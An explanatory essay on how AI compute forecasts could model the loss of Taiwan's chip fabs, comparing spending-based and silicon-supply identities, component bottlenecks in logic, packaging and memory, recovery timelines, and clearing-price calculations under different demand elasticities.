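# Modelling the loss of chip fabs in AI compute forecasts: a price rise or a limit on quantity

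## How compute forecasts turn spending into chips

Developers train and run AI systems on specialised chips. Researchers measure the computing power these chips deliver, called compute, in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as an addition or a multiplication. Many forecasts of AI progress begin with a forecast of compute. Forecasters usually estimate how much a developer will spend in a given year and multiply that by the compute one dollar buys.

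Suppose a laboratory spends $25 billion on hardware for its largest training run this year and $50 billion next year. If a forecaster assumes that better hardware will let each dollar buy about 1.4 times as much compute, the laboratory's compute is forecast to grow by a factor of about 2.8. The calculation gives the same result even if a war or blockade closes Taiwan's chip factories, the source of most of the world's advanced AI processors, just as that year begins. The budget still doubles and the price trend continues in the calculation, although nobody has made the chips. A forecaster can correct this by raising the price of chips or by limiting their number, and which correction is more natural depends on the forecast's formula.

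### Chips, stocks and prices

An AI chip is assembled from parts made in several factories. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review (2026) distinguishes processor chips, which compute on data, from memory chips, which store information for the processors. An AI chip needs both. A fab, a factory that makes chips on silicon wafers, produces the processor dies, the bare pieces of silicon that do the computing. Memory makers supply the required high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is stacked and sits beside the processor. Advanced packaging joins the dies and memory into one working chip. A shortage at any of these stages holds back production of finished AI chips.

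Closing a fab stops the flow of new chips but leaves the installed stock, meaning all the AI chips already made and in use. But that stock depends heavily on recent production. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI chip sales, estimated in November 2026 that compute capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. If the stock at the start of that year counts as 1, buyers added 1.6 during it, so about three-fifths of the compute at the end was less than twelve months old. Without any new chips that year, the world would have ended it with about 38 percent of the compute it otherwise had, even if no old chip wore out.

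Price-performance is the amount of compute that a dollar spent on hardware buys. The elasticity of supply is the percentage by which the quantity supplied rises when the price rises by one percent. If it is zero, a higher price produces no extra chips. The elasticity of demand, often written ε, is the percentage by which the quantity demanded falls when the price rises by one percent. Buyers with a low ε buy almost as much as before when chip prices rise.

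### Money times price-performance

The usual forecasting method rests on what may be called the spending identity:

training compute (FLOP) = dollars spent × FLOP per dollar

Carey had already split the growth of training compute into these two factors in 2018, according to the essay series *Transformative AI and Compute*. The best-known version is in Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report, *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*. Cotra, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, tried to estimate when a developer could afford to train transformative AI, a system with an effect on the world at least as profound as the Industrial Revolution's. For each future year, she multiplied the FLOP a dollar buys by the dollars a developer would spend on one training run, and then by a factor for better algorithms, which doesn't affect the supply of chips. Her figure for FLOP per dollar assumed that a run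 uses about a third of what its chips could do at full speed.

Epoch AI gave her central values in a 2022 summary of the report. The price of compute halves about every 2.5 years until it has fallen by a factor of a million. Spending on the largest run doubles every two years after 2025 until it reaches one percent of the largest economy's GDP. Price-performance therefore grows 1.32-fold a year and spending 1.41-fold, so compute for the largest run grows 1.87-fold a year.

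Cotra based her spending path on what companies could pay. Rose Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* quotes the reasoning. The largest technology firms held between $50 billion and somewhat over $100 billion in cash, and might borrow another $100 billion to $500 billion against their market value. By 2040, one of them could therefore spend hundreds of billions on a project to train a transformative model. Cotra guessed that a whole project costs two to ten times as much as the compute for its final run, which gave about $100 billion for the run itself, up from $1 billion in 2025. She based the long-run ceiling on the Manhattan and Apollo projects. All of these limits are on what a buyer could spend, and none reflects whether anyone could make $100 billion worth of chips for a single customer.

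She based her price path on engineering. *Transformative AI and Compute* divides a 144-fold improvement over roughly twenty years into a factor of 3 from more efficient transistors, a factor of 6 from designs specialised for deep learning, and three factors of 2. The first factor of 2 comes from chipmakers recovering their research costs over a longer period as progress slows, the second from buyers spreading the purchase price of a chip in the same way, and the third from economies of scale and finer optimisation. Heavy buying therefore appears in the list only through economies of scale, which make chips cheaper.

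Cotra thought these hardware figures were "the most likely to be knowably mistaken" of all the numbers in the report, and she said that she had neither read the semiconductor industry's own forecasts nor interviewed a hardware expert. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* describes a 2025 comparison with newer data in which John Crox found that she had underestimated the overall yearly growth of effective compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms).

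The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament shows how this framework treats a Taiwan war. Some of the questions put to its 169 forecasters match Cotra's inputs. One was about the lowest price of a fixed amount of processing speed in 2024, 2030 and 2050. Several forecasters considered Taiwan. One team wrote that a war there could raise prices or slow progress, and another observed that the United States might need decades to bring manufacturing home. But forecasters had to answer with a price, so they could account for a war only by giving a higher one, even if they expected chips to be unobtainable.

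Changes to such inputs can move a forecast by decades. The tournament's superforecasters, people with strong records of past prediction, expected the price of compute to halve every 4.1 years and spending to double every 8.4 years. When Hadshar put their median answers into Cotra's model, the median date for transformative AI moved from 2050 to about 2090, and most of the shift came from those two numbers. A war that changed either number for several years would therefore matter to the forecast. Epoch AI's summary of Cotra's report lists the omission of external events that could hamper development as a possible objection.

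### When buyers move the price

The spending identity is true by definition. It becomes a forecast when someone fills in its two factors, budget and price-performance, for a future year. Forecasters generally estimate these separately, taking the budget from corporate finance and price-performance from the historical trend. This assumes that a buyer's extra spending doesn't change the price or, in the terms above, that the elasticity of supply is infinite.

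The assumption that spending doesn't affect chip prices is reasonable for a single small buyer, whose orders barely change the price. It is harder to defend when all the large buyers expand at once. If the elasticity of supply is 1, doubling total spending raises both the price and the number of chips by 41 percent, whereas the forecast has the number of chips doubling. If the elasticity is zero, the price doubles and buyers get no more chips than before.

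Historical spending data also depend on this assumption. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* calculates the cost of past training runs from the compute they used and the general trend in the price-performance of graphics processors. By one such estimate, the cost grew about threefold a year between 2009 and 2022. This method is reasonable while prices stay near the trend, but it would understate what developers had paid in a year of scarcity.

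Some analysts did name the supply of chips as a separate limit. *AI and Compute*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, gave three reasons to expect slower growth in compute: the expense of training, the limited supply of AI chips, and the difficulty of managing traffic among very many processors. The spending identity accounts for the expense but has no term for chip supply.

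### Counting silicon instead of dollars

*Slowdown After 2028*, which Vladimir Nesov posted on the forum LessWrong in May 2025, contains a classic spending forecast. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 on about 24,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips, and a site at Abilene was to hold 400,000 to 500,000 of the newer Blackwell chips in 2026. That is about 160 times the raw speed in four years, or growth of 3.55-fold a year. For 2024 to 2026, Nesov divided the growth into cost, which rose 2.35-fold a year from $4–5 billion to $22–28 billion, and price-performance, which rose 1.42-fold a year. At the same pace, a training system would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. Nesov considered the first figure borderline plausible, but the second implausible without a great advance in what AI can do. Once budgets stop growing, compute grows only as fast as price-performance, at 1.4-fold a year.

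A commenter who posts as romeo, and who worked on the AI 2027 scenario, worried that this breakdown depended on things like chip designers' profit margins, and offered a different one:

training compute (FLOP) = FLOP per second per mm² of chip × mm² of chips produced worldwide × share of those chips in the training run × training time in seconds

This supply identity has no dollar term and includes fab output directly, as the area of silicon produced. For the following three years, romeo expected annual growth of 1.35-fold in efficiency per unit of area, 1.65-fold in area produced (both rates are those in AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*), and 1.5-fold in the share of chips used in the largest run. Training time drops out because it is held constant. The product is about 3.3, which romeo rounded to 3.4, compared with Nesov's 3.55. The difference matters little, because the 3.55 covers 2022 to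 2026, and Nesov's own factors for the last two of those years, 2.35 and 1.42, also multiply to about 3.3.

The two commentators disagreed about the years after 2028. In romeo's view, some of the current growth could happen only once. AI was taking just 5 to 10 percent of the most advanced production at TSMC, Taiwan's leading chipmaker, and was using up spare capacity as fast as packaging and memory allowed. When the spare capacity is gone, growth has to wait for new fabs. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, a later projection, has the growth of world AI compute slowing to 1.25-fold a year by 2031 for similar reasons, chiefly a bottleneck in the machines that print the finest patterns on wafers. Growth from using a larger share of chips in one run is also limited, since that share cannot pass 100 percent. For the long run, romeo's median guesses were 1.3 for area and 1.2 for efficiency, or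 1.56 together, which is faster than Nesov's 1.4.

romeo suspected that the count in silicon came out higher than the count in dollars because Nesov had kept profit margins fixed. If investment slows, sellers have to compete for orders, their margins collapse, and a dollar buys more compute than the trend implies. Nesov replied with a cost estimate for a campus of 100,000 H100s, the Nvidia chips used in the 2024 systems. Servers cost about $34,000 per chip, and networking, land, buildings and power bring the total to about $49,000. Even if 90 percent of the server price were profit, removing all of it would cut the total by 62 percent. At 1.4-fold growth a year, the next 2,000-fold increase in compute takes more than twenty years, and a saving of that size would bring it forward by less than three. romeo agreed that margins could not explain the whole difference.

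The argument was about a glut, but it applies equally to a shortage. Both sides accepted that the price of a chip includes a margin that moves with demand, which the plain spending identity leaves out. Sellers will not supply chips below cost for long, so the margin can fall only so far, which is why Nesov could quantify the fall. A shortage raises the margin, and cost does not limit how high it can go.

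Nesov and romeo ended close together. Nesov allowed for some continued growth in investment, and romeo noted that 1.3 × 1.2 on the supply side and 1.1 × 1.4 on the spending side both give about 1.55-fold a year. Nesov still saw little use in the supply view for a single company, whose share of the world's chips looked like a ratio of two unrelated numbers, at least while that share stayed away from the extremes. But when fabs close, the same order becomes a much larger share of the remaining supply, so the two numbers are no longer unrelated.

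In a later comment, romeo linked the two formulas by explaining that FLOP per dollar is FLOP per unit of chip area multiplied by the chip area a dollar buys. The first factor depends on chip design, which losing a fab doesn't change, while the second depends on the market. romeo expected the area per dollar to improve by about 1.1-fold a year through 2045, with much of that coming from a one-off fall in Nvidia's margin. Nesov doubted that the cost per unit of area would fall, since wafers are getting more complicated to produce, and the Stanford Emerging Technology Review reports that manufacturing cost per unit of area has risen. Spending on chips can grow faster than the area produced even when no fabs are lost. According to Deloitte's *semiconductor industry outlook*, chip revenue was on course to rise 22 percent in 2025 while wafer shipments rose an estimated 5.4 percent, though part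 of that gap will reflect a shift towards expensive AI chips rather than higher prices for the same product.

### What the modeller holds fixed

Both identities hold for any past year. The number of chips a laboratory received equals its spending divided by the price it paid, and those chips were some share of what the fabs produced. To forecast a future year, a modeller can set the budget and the price and calculate the number of chips from them, with no limit on how large that number can be. The alternative is to start from supply by setting the fabs' output and the laboratory's share, which implies a price even if nobody calculates it.

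In an invented example, chips don't improve and price alone decides who gets them. In the first year an installed chip costs $50,000 and the world produces 5 million, so the laboratory's $25 billion buys 500,000 chips, a tenth of the total. Then the fabs close, output drops to 2 million, and every buyer doubles its budget. At the old price, the laboratory's $50 billion would buy a million chips, and all buyers together would want 10 million, five times the output. The supply identity gives the laboratory only 200,000 chips, since its share is still a tenth. The two calculations agree only if the price rises to $250,000 a chip. A modeller who works from spending can reach the right answer by entering that fivefold price, but has to know that output is 2 million to calculate it.

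The supply identity can also go wrong, because it depends on the share the modeller assumes. If this laboratory doubles its budget and the other buyers leave theirs unchanged, the price settles at $137,500 and the laboratory gets about 364,000 chips, or 18 percent of the total. A modeller who had kept its share at 10 percent would have missed almost half of those chips.

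## What the loss of Taiwan's fabs takes out of AI chip supply

In the example above, the closure cut world output from 5 million chips to 2 million, but those numbers were invented. To replace them, a modeller has to work out how much of each component Taiwan makes and how much factories elsewhere could supply, in the first months and in later years.

### The scarcest component sets the output

Because each AI chip takes logic dies (the processor dies), packaging and HBM in fixed proportions, output is the smallest of three quantities:

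AI chips = min(logic dies ÷ dies per chip, packaging places ÷ places per chip, HBM stacks ÷ stacks per chip)

Suppose each chip takes two dies, eight HBM stacks and one place on a packaging line. With 200,000 dies, 800,000 stacks and 100,000 places a month, manufacturers can finish 100,000 chips a month. If only 10,000 places remain, they can finish only 10,000, however much they pay for dies or memory.

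Apple had a milder version of this problem in 2026, when AI demand had made memory scarce. TechSpot reported that production of the new iPhone's processor was going smoothly, but TSMC was holding about $1 billion worth of finished processors because Apple and its assemblers could not get enough mobile DRAM, a phone's working memory. People involved still expected to meet initial demand. The processors kept their value because Apple could use them as soon as memory arrived. For AI chips, losing Taiwan would cause the reverse shortage, and Korean memory would go unused for lack of processors.

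The rule holds however cheap the missing component is. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025, memory accounted for 63 percent of the component cost of AI chips, packaging for 15 percent and logic dies for 13 to 14 percent. Losing every logic die would stop production, but a model that weighted components by cost would predict that output falls by only about a seventh. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, concludes that if a component is a small part of a product's cost, even a large rise in its price barely changes that cost, so the threat comes from losing the component altogether.

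### How much of each component Taiwan makes

The most familiar figure, that Taiwan makes 92 percent of leading-edge logic chips, is several years old. In 2024, the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), an American trade body, and the consultancy BCG published newer shares, based on 2022 capacity for processes below 10 nanometres (nm). A smaller number means a newer process that fits more circuitry into the same area. SIA's summary of the study, *Emerging Resilience in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2024), puts the American share at zero. TechSpot's *More than a quarter of advanced chip production* puts South Korea's at 31 percent, so Taiwan had at most 69 percent. Bloomberg Economics, using capacity data for 2024, puts Taiwan's share of cutting-edge logic at 62 percent.

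The figure of about 90 percent that is still in use is TSMC's share of production, not Taiwan's. Schell, Diamond and Ellis write in *Silicon Triangle* that TSMC makes more than 90 percent of leading-edge chips, and Epoch AI assumes that TSMC had a share of about 90 percent for wafers at 3 to 5 nm in 2025. TSMC's total includes its output in Arizona, which a closure in Taiwan would not stop. But the leading AI chips use 3 to 5 nm processes, whereas Bloomberg's 62 percent probably covers a wider range, in which other companies' factories have a larger share.

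Together, these estimates suggest that between 10 and 38 percent of the relevant logic capacity would survive. Reports from 2026 point towards the lower part of that range for the newest AI chips. According to TechNode's *TSMC 3nm capacity still tight* (2026), TSMC could process 160,000 to 175,000 wafers a month at 3 nm in the second quarter, mainly at Fab 18, a single complex in southern Taiwan. According to a Korean news report, *TSMC, AI 수요에 첨단 반도체 증산⋯美·日 생산도 확대* (정, 2026), TSMC plans to process 180,000 wafers a month at 3 nm at the end of 2026 and 210,000 by the middle of 2027. Its plans for 2 nm are 90,000 and 110,000 on the same dates. TSMC intends to add lines in Arizona and Japan as well as in Taiwan, so the surviving share should grow, but the published totals are not broken down by site.

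Advanced packaging is at least as concentrated. By Akimitsu's measure, TSMC does close to 90 percent of the packaging that current AI chips require. Nearly all of its lines for this work are in Taiwan. Its method, chip-on-wafer-on-substrate (CoWoS), places the logic dies and HBM side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring, because conventional packaging cannot connect them densely enough. Dies made in Arizona need this step too, so an American fab alone does not produce finished AI chips.

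Statistics for the whole chip industry understate this concentration. *Emerging Resilience in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Varadarajan, Koch-Weser and colleagues, 2024), the full SIA and BCG study, puts Taiwan's 2022 share at 18 percent of all wafer fabrication and 28 percent of all assembly, testing and packaging. Those totals include chips for cars and household appliances. A modeller who used these shares for AI chips would conclude that most of the supply would survive the loss of Taiwan's fabs.

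High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the component least exposed to a closure in Taiwan. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make essentially all of it. The first two are Korean, and Micron is American but has memory plants in Taiwan. A blockade of Taiwan alone would leave most of their output intact. A wider war might disrupt supply, because ships would have to carry the memory out of a combat zone. Bloomberg Economics assumes reduced port capacity in South Korea and Japan in its war scenario.

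### What the remaining factories could make

Samsung and Intel are the two main alternatives to TSMC for advanced logic. Their capacity cannot directly replace TSMC's, because engineers design a chip for one manufacturer's process and have to rework the design before another can make it. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) lists the main AI chips that moved to TSMC's 3 nm processes: Nvidia's Rubin, Google's TPU v7 and Amazon's Trainium3. None of these chips could switch to Samsung in the week after a closure.

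Some designs already have a second source. Tesla has arranged for both Samsung and TSMC to make its AI5 and AI6 chips, and Chiam and colleagues report that Samsung has also entered Nvidia's data-centre supply chain. The American government backs Intel as a contract manufacturer. But Intel buys 3 nm wafers from TSMC for some of its laptop and desktop processors, so after a closure it would have to use part of its own capacity to replace them or give up those sales.

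Packaging also has alternative suppliers. TSMC has outsourced CoWoS work to ASE, ASE's subsidiary SPIL, and Amkor. ASE and SPIL are Taiwanese, so a blockade would stop much of their work too, but Amkor is an American company with plants in several countries. When Nvidia expected export licences for H200 chips for China, it turned to Amkor to package them. Intel has a competing method called EMIB, which Google and Amazon have adopted to differing degrees for their own chips. Other companies can therefore do the work, but it isn't clear from these arrangements how much they could do at short notice.

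The remaining plants might also lose output because they depend on Taiwan. Bloomberg Economics models this by treating chips as a "golden screw", a part that a production line can't run without, and assuming that output in industries that use chips falls in line with chip supply. In its blockade scenario, advanced electronics output drops by 60 percent, close to Taiwan's 62 percent share of cutting-edge logic. In its war scenario, output drops by 75 percent outside China, because factories elsewhere also lose Taiwanese materials and packaging and face export controls and shipping disruption.

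Neither figure is a good estimate for AI chips. Bloomberg's calculation covers broad industries, and most of their products don't need CoWoS. Under the minimum rule, the supply of AI chips would fall further than that of advanced electronics in general if only a tenth of AI chip packaging capacity survived.

### When money can bid capacity away

A surviving factory can change what it makes. If AI companies can pay more than phone makers, they can take over wafers that would have gone into phones. How much this helps depends on how much of the surviving factories' capacity other industries were using.

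Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, used over 90 percent of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM supply but only about 12 percent of its 3 to 5 nm logic. Epoch converted estimated chip sales into wafers and memory, using each chip's die size and the proportion of dies that work, and then divided by the world's supply. The shares depend on estimated prices and sales volumes, but the gap between 12 and 90 percent is too wide for errors in those estimates to matter much.

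According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), logic constrained AI chip production less than packaging and HBM did, because AI chip designers could expand their share of logic capacity by outbidding other customers. Almost all packaging and HBM capacity already served AI, so growth had to wait for new production lines. The four designers' share of packaging fell to roughly 80 to 85 percent as TSMC expanded through 2025, which still left few other customers to outbid.

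The same reasoning gives a limit on output after a loss. Let *s* be the share of a component's capacity that survives and *a* the share AI was using before. If AI buyers outbid everyone else and can use everything they win, then

AI output allowed by that component = *s* ÷ *a*, up to a maximum of 100 percent of its former level.

For logic in 2025, with a tenth of capacity surviving and AI previously using 12 percent, the limit is 10 ÷ 12, or 83 percent of former output. If AI buyers kept only their old share of the surviving wafers, it would be 10 percent. For packaging, with a tenth surviving and AI previously using 90 percent, the limit is 10 ÷ 90, or 11 percent. Under the minimum rule, AI chip output therefore falls to about 11 percent of its former level, no matter how many wafers AI companies can buy that would have gone to phones.

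AI's share of logic has since risen sharply. Chiam and colleagues estimate that AI takes just under 60 percent of TSMC's 3 nm output in 2026. They model 86 percent for 2027, when AI would displace nearly all 3 nm wafers for phones and ordinary processors. Part of that shift comes from phone makers moving to 2 nm anyway.

Comparing 60 percent with Epoch's 12 percent exaggerates the change. Chiam and colleagues count only 3 nm wafers and include the ordinary processors and networking chips in AI servers, while Epoch counts only four designers' AI chips, as a share of all 3 to 5 nm wafers. If 3 nm output averages 150,000 wafers a month in 2026, AI's 60 percent comes to about 1.1 million wafers over the year. Epoch estimated total 3 to 5 nm supply at 3.2 to 3.5 million wafers for 2025, and TSMC's expansion may bring it closer to 4 million in 2026. AI's share of that total would be roughly a quarter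 to a third, even before counting Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which still use the older process and were due to outsell Rubin in 2026.

The table applies the formula to these shares. Each result is the level of AI output that logic chips alone would allow, relative to the level before the loss.

| AI's share of logic before the loss | 10% of logic survives | 38% of logic survives |
|---|---|---|
| 12% (3–5 nm, 2025) | 83% | 100% |
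| 30% (3–5 nm, 2026, rough estimate) | 33% | 100% |
| 60% (3 nm only, 2026) | 17% | 63% |
| 86% (3 nm only, 2027, modelled) | 12% | 44% |

These limits are generous because they assume that AI companies can use any advanced wafer they win from other buyers. The right-hand column is especially generous for 3 nm, where Fab 18 dominates production. The trend down each column still matters for a forecast. In 2025, AI companies that found a replacement for Taiwan's packaging could have restored most of their chip supply by outbidding phone makers for logic wafers. By 2027, they may have hardly any other buyers left to outbid at 3 nm, so the supply of logic wafers could limit output almost as much as packaging.

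Almost nobody outside AI uses HBM, but its manufacturers also make ordinary DRAM and can switch wafers between the two. Chiam and colleagues calculate that a 25 percent cut in shipments of consumer devices would free memory equal to nearly 80 percent of 2026 HBM demand, measured in bits. HBM needs about three times as much wafer area per bit, so the freed wafers would meet only about a quarter of that demand. After a closure in Taiwan, switching wafers to HBM would matter only if the war also cut Korean supply. Otherwise, HBM supply would exceed what the remaining dies and packaging lines could use, and manufacturers would have reason to switch wafers back to ordinary DRAM.

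### The first months

Chips already in production would soften the loss at first. Manufacturers make the logic dies roughly 16 weeks before an AI chip ships and package them roughly 8 weeks before, according to Epoch AI. If the fabs stopped but the packaging lines and ports kept working, finished chips would continue to arrive for about 16 weeks, which at a steady rate is 31 percent of a year's output. If packaging stopped too, they would arrive for only about 8 weeks, or 15 percent of a year's output. A blockade could reduce the supply further by trapping finished chips that had not yet left the island.

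Companies hold stocks beyond this pipeline, but more of some components than others. Epoch assumes that the raw materials on Nvidia's and AMD's books are mainly HBM, which is useless without dies. Chinese buyers also built a large stockpile of HBM, with Samsung shipping them an estimated 7 million stacks in December 2024, before new American export controls closed off the market. At eight stacks per chip, that would be enough for about 875,000 AI chips, if the buyers could also get the dies and packaging.

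During these months the elasticity of supply is close to zero, meaning that a higher price has almost no effect on the number of new chips. Buyers can compete for stocks and finished chips, and holders of spare chips might sell, but factories need at least about four months to turn a new order into an AI chip.

### The first two years

After that, diversion and new packaging lines begin to affect supply. Chiam and colleagues estimate how many AI chips diversion could add while Taiwan's fabs are still running. Phone makers were due to use 437,000 wafers at 3 nm in 2026. Moving 5 percent of them to AI would yield about 100,000 more Rubin processors, and moving 25 percent would yield about 700,000 more, or 1.5 million TPU v7s instead. These estimates assume that buyers could also find the packaging and memory.

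Most of those phone wafers come from Taiwan, so a closure would eliminate them along with the AI wafers. AI companies would have to divert what Samsung, Intel and TSMC's overseas plants still made. Samsung, for instance, produces about a third of the processors for its own phones, according to the Bloomberg analysis. Diversion would be slow even if AI companies offered very high prices from the first day, because designers would need time to adapt their chips.

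According to estimates used by Epoch AI, CoWoS packaging capacity grew nearly fivefold in two years, from 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025. 정 mentions a goal of 260,000 by the end of 2028. If packaging companies outside Taiwan started with a tenth of the old capacity and grew at the 2023–2025 rate, they would reach about half of it after two years. That is optimistic, because TSMC expanded with its own engineers and suppliers nearby, and these companies would not have access to much of that expertise.

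Logic capacity grows more slowly. TSMC plans to increase 3 nm capacity by about 70 percent between the end of 2025 and the middle of 2027, partly by converting 5 nm equipment. If only a tenth of capacity survived, the same percentage growth would raise it to just 17 percent of its level before the loss. Chiam and colleagues trace the limit to cleanroom space, the dust-free floor area that a company must build before it can install any machines. They expect TSMC to fall short of demand for two years even with record investment. *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) still reported shortages at 3 nm, 2 nm and in packaging in September 2026, so there was little idle capacity.

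Packaging would therefore probably limit output first, and logic production would become the limit as new packaging lines opened. A modeller who represents the whole loss with one fixed percentage would miss that change. Higher prices could also ease the packaging limit sooner than the logic limit, because investment can add packaging capacity within a year or two, while advanced fabs take longer.

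### How long a full recovery would take

New fabs would eventually replace the lost ones. Varadarajan and colleagues say a wafer fabrication project can take five years or more to bring into operation, though some projects would already be under way when a war began. SIA expects the American share of advanced logic capacity to reach 28 percent in 2032, and TechSpot gives forecasts from the same study of about 12 percent for Europe and Japan together and 9 percent for South Korea. Even on those forecasts, about half the capacity would still be in Taiwan or mainland China. Every new leading-edge fab would also need lithography machines, which print the circuit patterns, from the only company that makes them.

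Published estimates of the recovery time differ widely. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, a forum post on how a conflict would affect AI forecasts, cites two. One, from a report, is that other companies would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC. The other, from an online discussion, is that world microprocessor output would fall to "early 2000s levels for perhaps 15 years".

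The two estimates measure different things. The 20-month estimate is for catching up with TSMC, which a rival could do by matching its technology without matching its volume. The post cites the number from the report without explaining how the report reached it. Twenty months looks too short as a forecast of when AI companies could again buy as many chips as before, because Chiam and colleagues expect TSMC to need longer than that to relieve the current shortage, even with its fabs intact.

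The 15-year estimate is for total output and is based on the time needed to rebuild fabs, equipment and engineering knowledge. The discussion includes no calculation to support it. The estimate also seems hard to reconcile with the capacity of plants outside Taiwan, unless those plants also fail for lack of Taiwanese supplies. Bloomberg's war scenario allows for such failures and still leaves a quarter of advanced electronics production outside China in the first year.

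Other published estimates fall between these or measure something else. The US-Taiwan Business Council's *U.S., Taiwan, and Semiconductors* describes replacing Taiwan-made chips as nearly impossible, even over several years. Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan to up defense spending and develop Iron Dome-inspired missile protection* reports an expert's warning that one well-placed missile could stop new iPhones for three years. It also gives an estimate that the United States would need at least 20 years to become independent of Taiwan and China in chips. American buyers could recover much sooner, though, by importing from South Korea, Japan or Europe.

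Given the construction times, AI chip supply would more plausibly take several years to recover than either 20 months or 15 years, with packaging returning before logic. The estimate also depends on whether recovery means returning to prewar output or catching up with a prewar forecast. TSMC was planning to expand so fast that restoring the old output after five years would still leave supply far below what the forecast had assumed for that date.

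## How high prices go when chips are scarce

If packaging lines outside Taiwan can handle only about a tenth of the old volume, buyers who used to get ten AI chips between them have to compete for one. When price alone decides who gets it, the price rises to the clearing price, the level at which buyers want no more chips than are available. Sellers sometimes charge less and choose their customers in other ways, but a modeller who wants to represent a shortage as a price first needs to estimate the clearing price.

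### The clearing-price formula

How far the price has to rise depends on how readily buyers give up, which is what the elasticity of demand ε measures. Hull and Sattath (2026), in *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use*, give the exact definition:

ε = −(P ÷ Q) × (dQ ÷ dP)

Here Q is the quantity that buyers want at price P, and dQ ÷ dP is the change in that quantity for a very small change in price. If ε is the same at every price, demand has to follow Q = A × P^(−ε), where A is a constant that sets the size of the market. Dividing this equation for the market after the loss by the same equation for the market before it removes A. Solving for the price gives

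price ratio = (quantity ratio)^(−1/ε)

Total spending is price times quantity, so it changes by (quantity ratio)^(1 − 1/ε).

After a 90 percent cut, the quantity ratio is 0.1. With ε = 0.5, the price rises 100-fold and total spending rises tenfold. With ε = 1, the price rises tenfold and spending stays the same. With ε = 2, the price rises about 3.2-fold and spending falls to 0.32 of its old level, because so many buyers leave rather than pay more.

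In the middle case, ε = 1, buyers have fixed budgets and spend the same amount whatever a chip costs. In the invented example of the laboratory with $50 billion to spend, the lost output alone would have raised the price 2.5-fold. The price rose fivefold because every buyer had also doubled its budget.

These results depend heavily on the assumption that ε stays constant. Hull and Sattath, who study the electricity use of cryptocurrency mining, use a straight-line demand curve for much of their analysis: Q = 1 + γ × (1 − P), where γ is the elasticity at the starting price. For a 90 percent cut in quantity (Q = 0.1), their equation gives a price of 1 + 0.9 ÷ γ. The table compares the two curves for this cut.

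| Elasticity at the old price | Price ratio, constant elasticity | Price ratio, straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 | 2.8 |
| 1 | 10 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 3.2 | 1.45 |

If the demand curve is a straight line, buyers become more sensitive as the price rises, until none are left. If elasticity is constant, some demand remains at any price. The two curves give similar results for small changes: at ε = 0.5, a 5 percent cut in supply raises the price by 10 percent on the straight line and 11 percent with constant elasticity. But economists can estimate elasticities only from price changes that have happened, and those are mostly small. Even a very good estimate of ε therefore doesn't settle whether a 90 percent cut would roughly triple the price or multiply it by a hundred.

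### Computing time comes from the whole stock

The calculation so far treats a year's new chips as if they were all the chips in the world. But users want computing time, which chips from earlier years also supply. The hourly rental price of a chip therefore depends on the whole installed stock.

Suppose the stock of chips was due to double in a year, from 1 to 2, and the loss of fabs removes 90 percent of the new chips. The stock then reaches 1.1, which is 55 percent of the trend. At ε = 0.5, the rental price is 0.55^(−2), or about 3.3 times the trend. Applying the 90 percent cut to the whole stock, rather than only to the new chips, would have given 100 times the trend.

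The gap between the two answers narrows if the shortage lasts. In the next table, the stock was due to double every year, but the surviving factories add only 0.1 a year, and no chips wear out.

| Year after the loss | Stock on trend | Stock after the loss | Share of trend | Rent relative to trend, ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 | ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.1 | 55% | 3.3 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.2 | 30% | 11 | 3.3 | 1.8 |
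| 3 | 8 | 1.3 | 16% | 38 | 6.2 | 2.5 |

Rents rise each year even though the stock grows slightly, because demand is assumed to grow much faster. The faster the industry was growing before the loss, the sooner the shortage becomes severe. At the recent growth rate of 2.6-fold a year, the same 90 percent cut would leave the stock at 45 percent of trend after one year and the rent at five times trend, again with ε = 0.5.

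All of these multiples are relative to the trend price, which was due to fall. If the rent for an hour of computing would have fallen by a factor of 1.4 over the year, a rent of 3.3 times trend is about 2.4 times the rent on the day the fabs closed. A modeller should therefore apply the 3.3 to a forecast that already includes falling prices, because applying it to the old price overstates the increase.

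Wear would reduce the stock further, but scarcity also gives owners a reason to keep old chips running. Nvidia's H100 went on sale in 2022 and would normally lose value as newer chips arrive. In 2026, without any loss of fabs, its rent instead rose 22 percent in a month as companies short of the newer Blackwell and Rubin chips turned to it (정, 2026, *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*).

### From rents to the price of a chip

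A buyer of a chip is buying all the hours it will run. The most that a buyer who cares only about income should pay is the sum of the rents the chip will earn, minus running costs, with later years discounted for interest:

chip price = Σ (rent in year t − running cost in year t) ÷ (1 + interest rate)^t

Running costs are a small share of a chip's rent. Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026) puts the rent of an H100 at roughly $2 an hour, or over $15,000 a year, and its electricity at about $1,000 a year. When rents rise, nearly all of the increase goes to the chip's owner.

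The price of a new chip just after a closure depends heavily on how long buyers think the recovery will take. In an invented example, a chip was due to earn $15,000, $12,000, $9,000 and $6,000 over four years, after running costs. Ignoring interest, it is worth $42,000. If its earnings instead rise in line with the rents in the table for ε = 1, extended to a fourth year, the chip becomes worth about $191,000, or 4.6 times as much, although rents are only 1.8 times trend in the first year. If buyers expected the stock to be back on trend after one year, the chip would be worth about $54,000, a rise of 29 percent.

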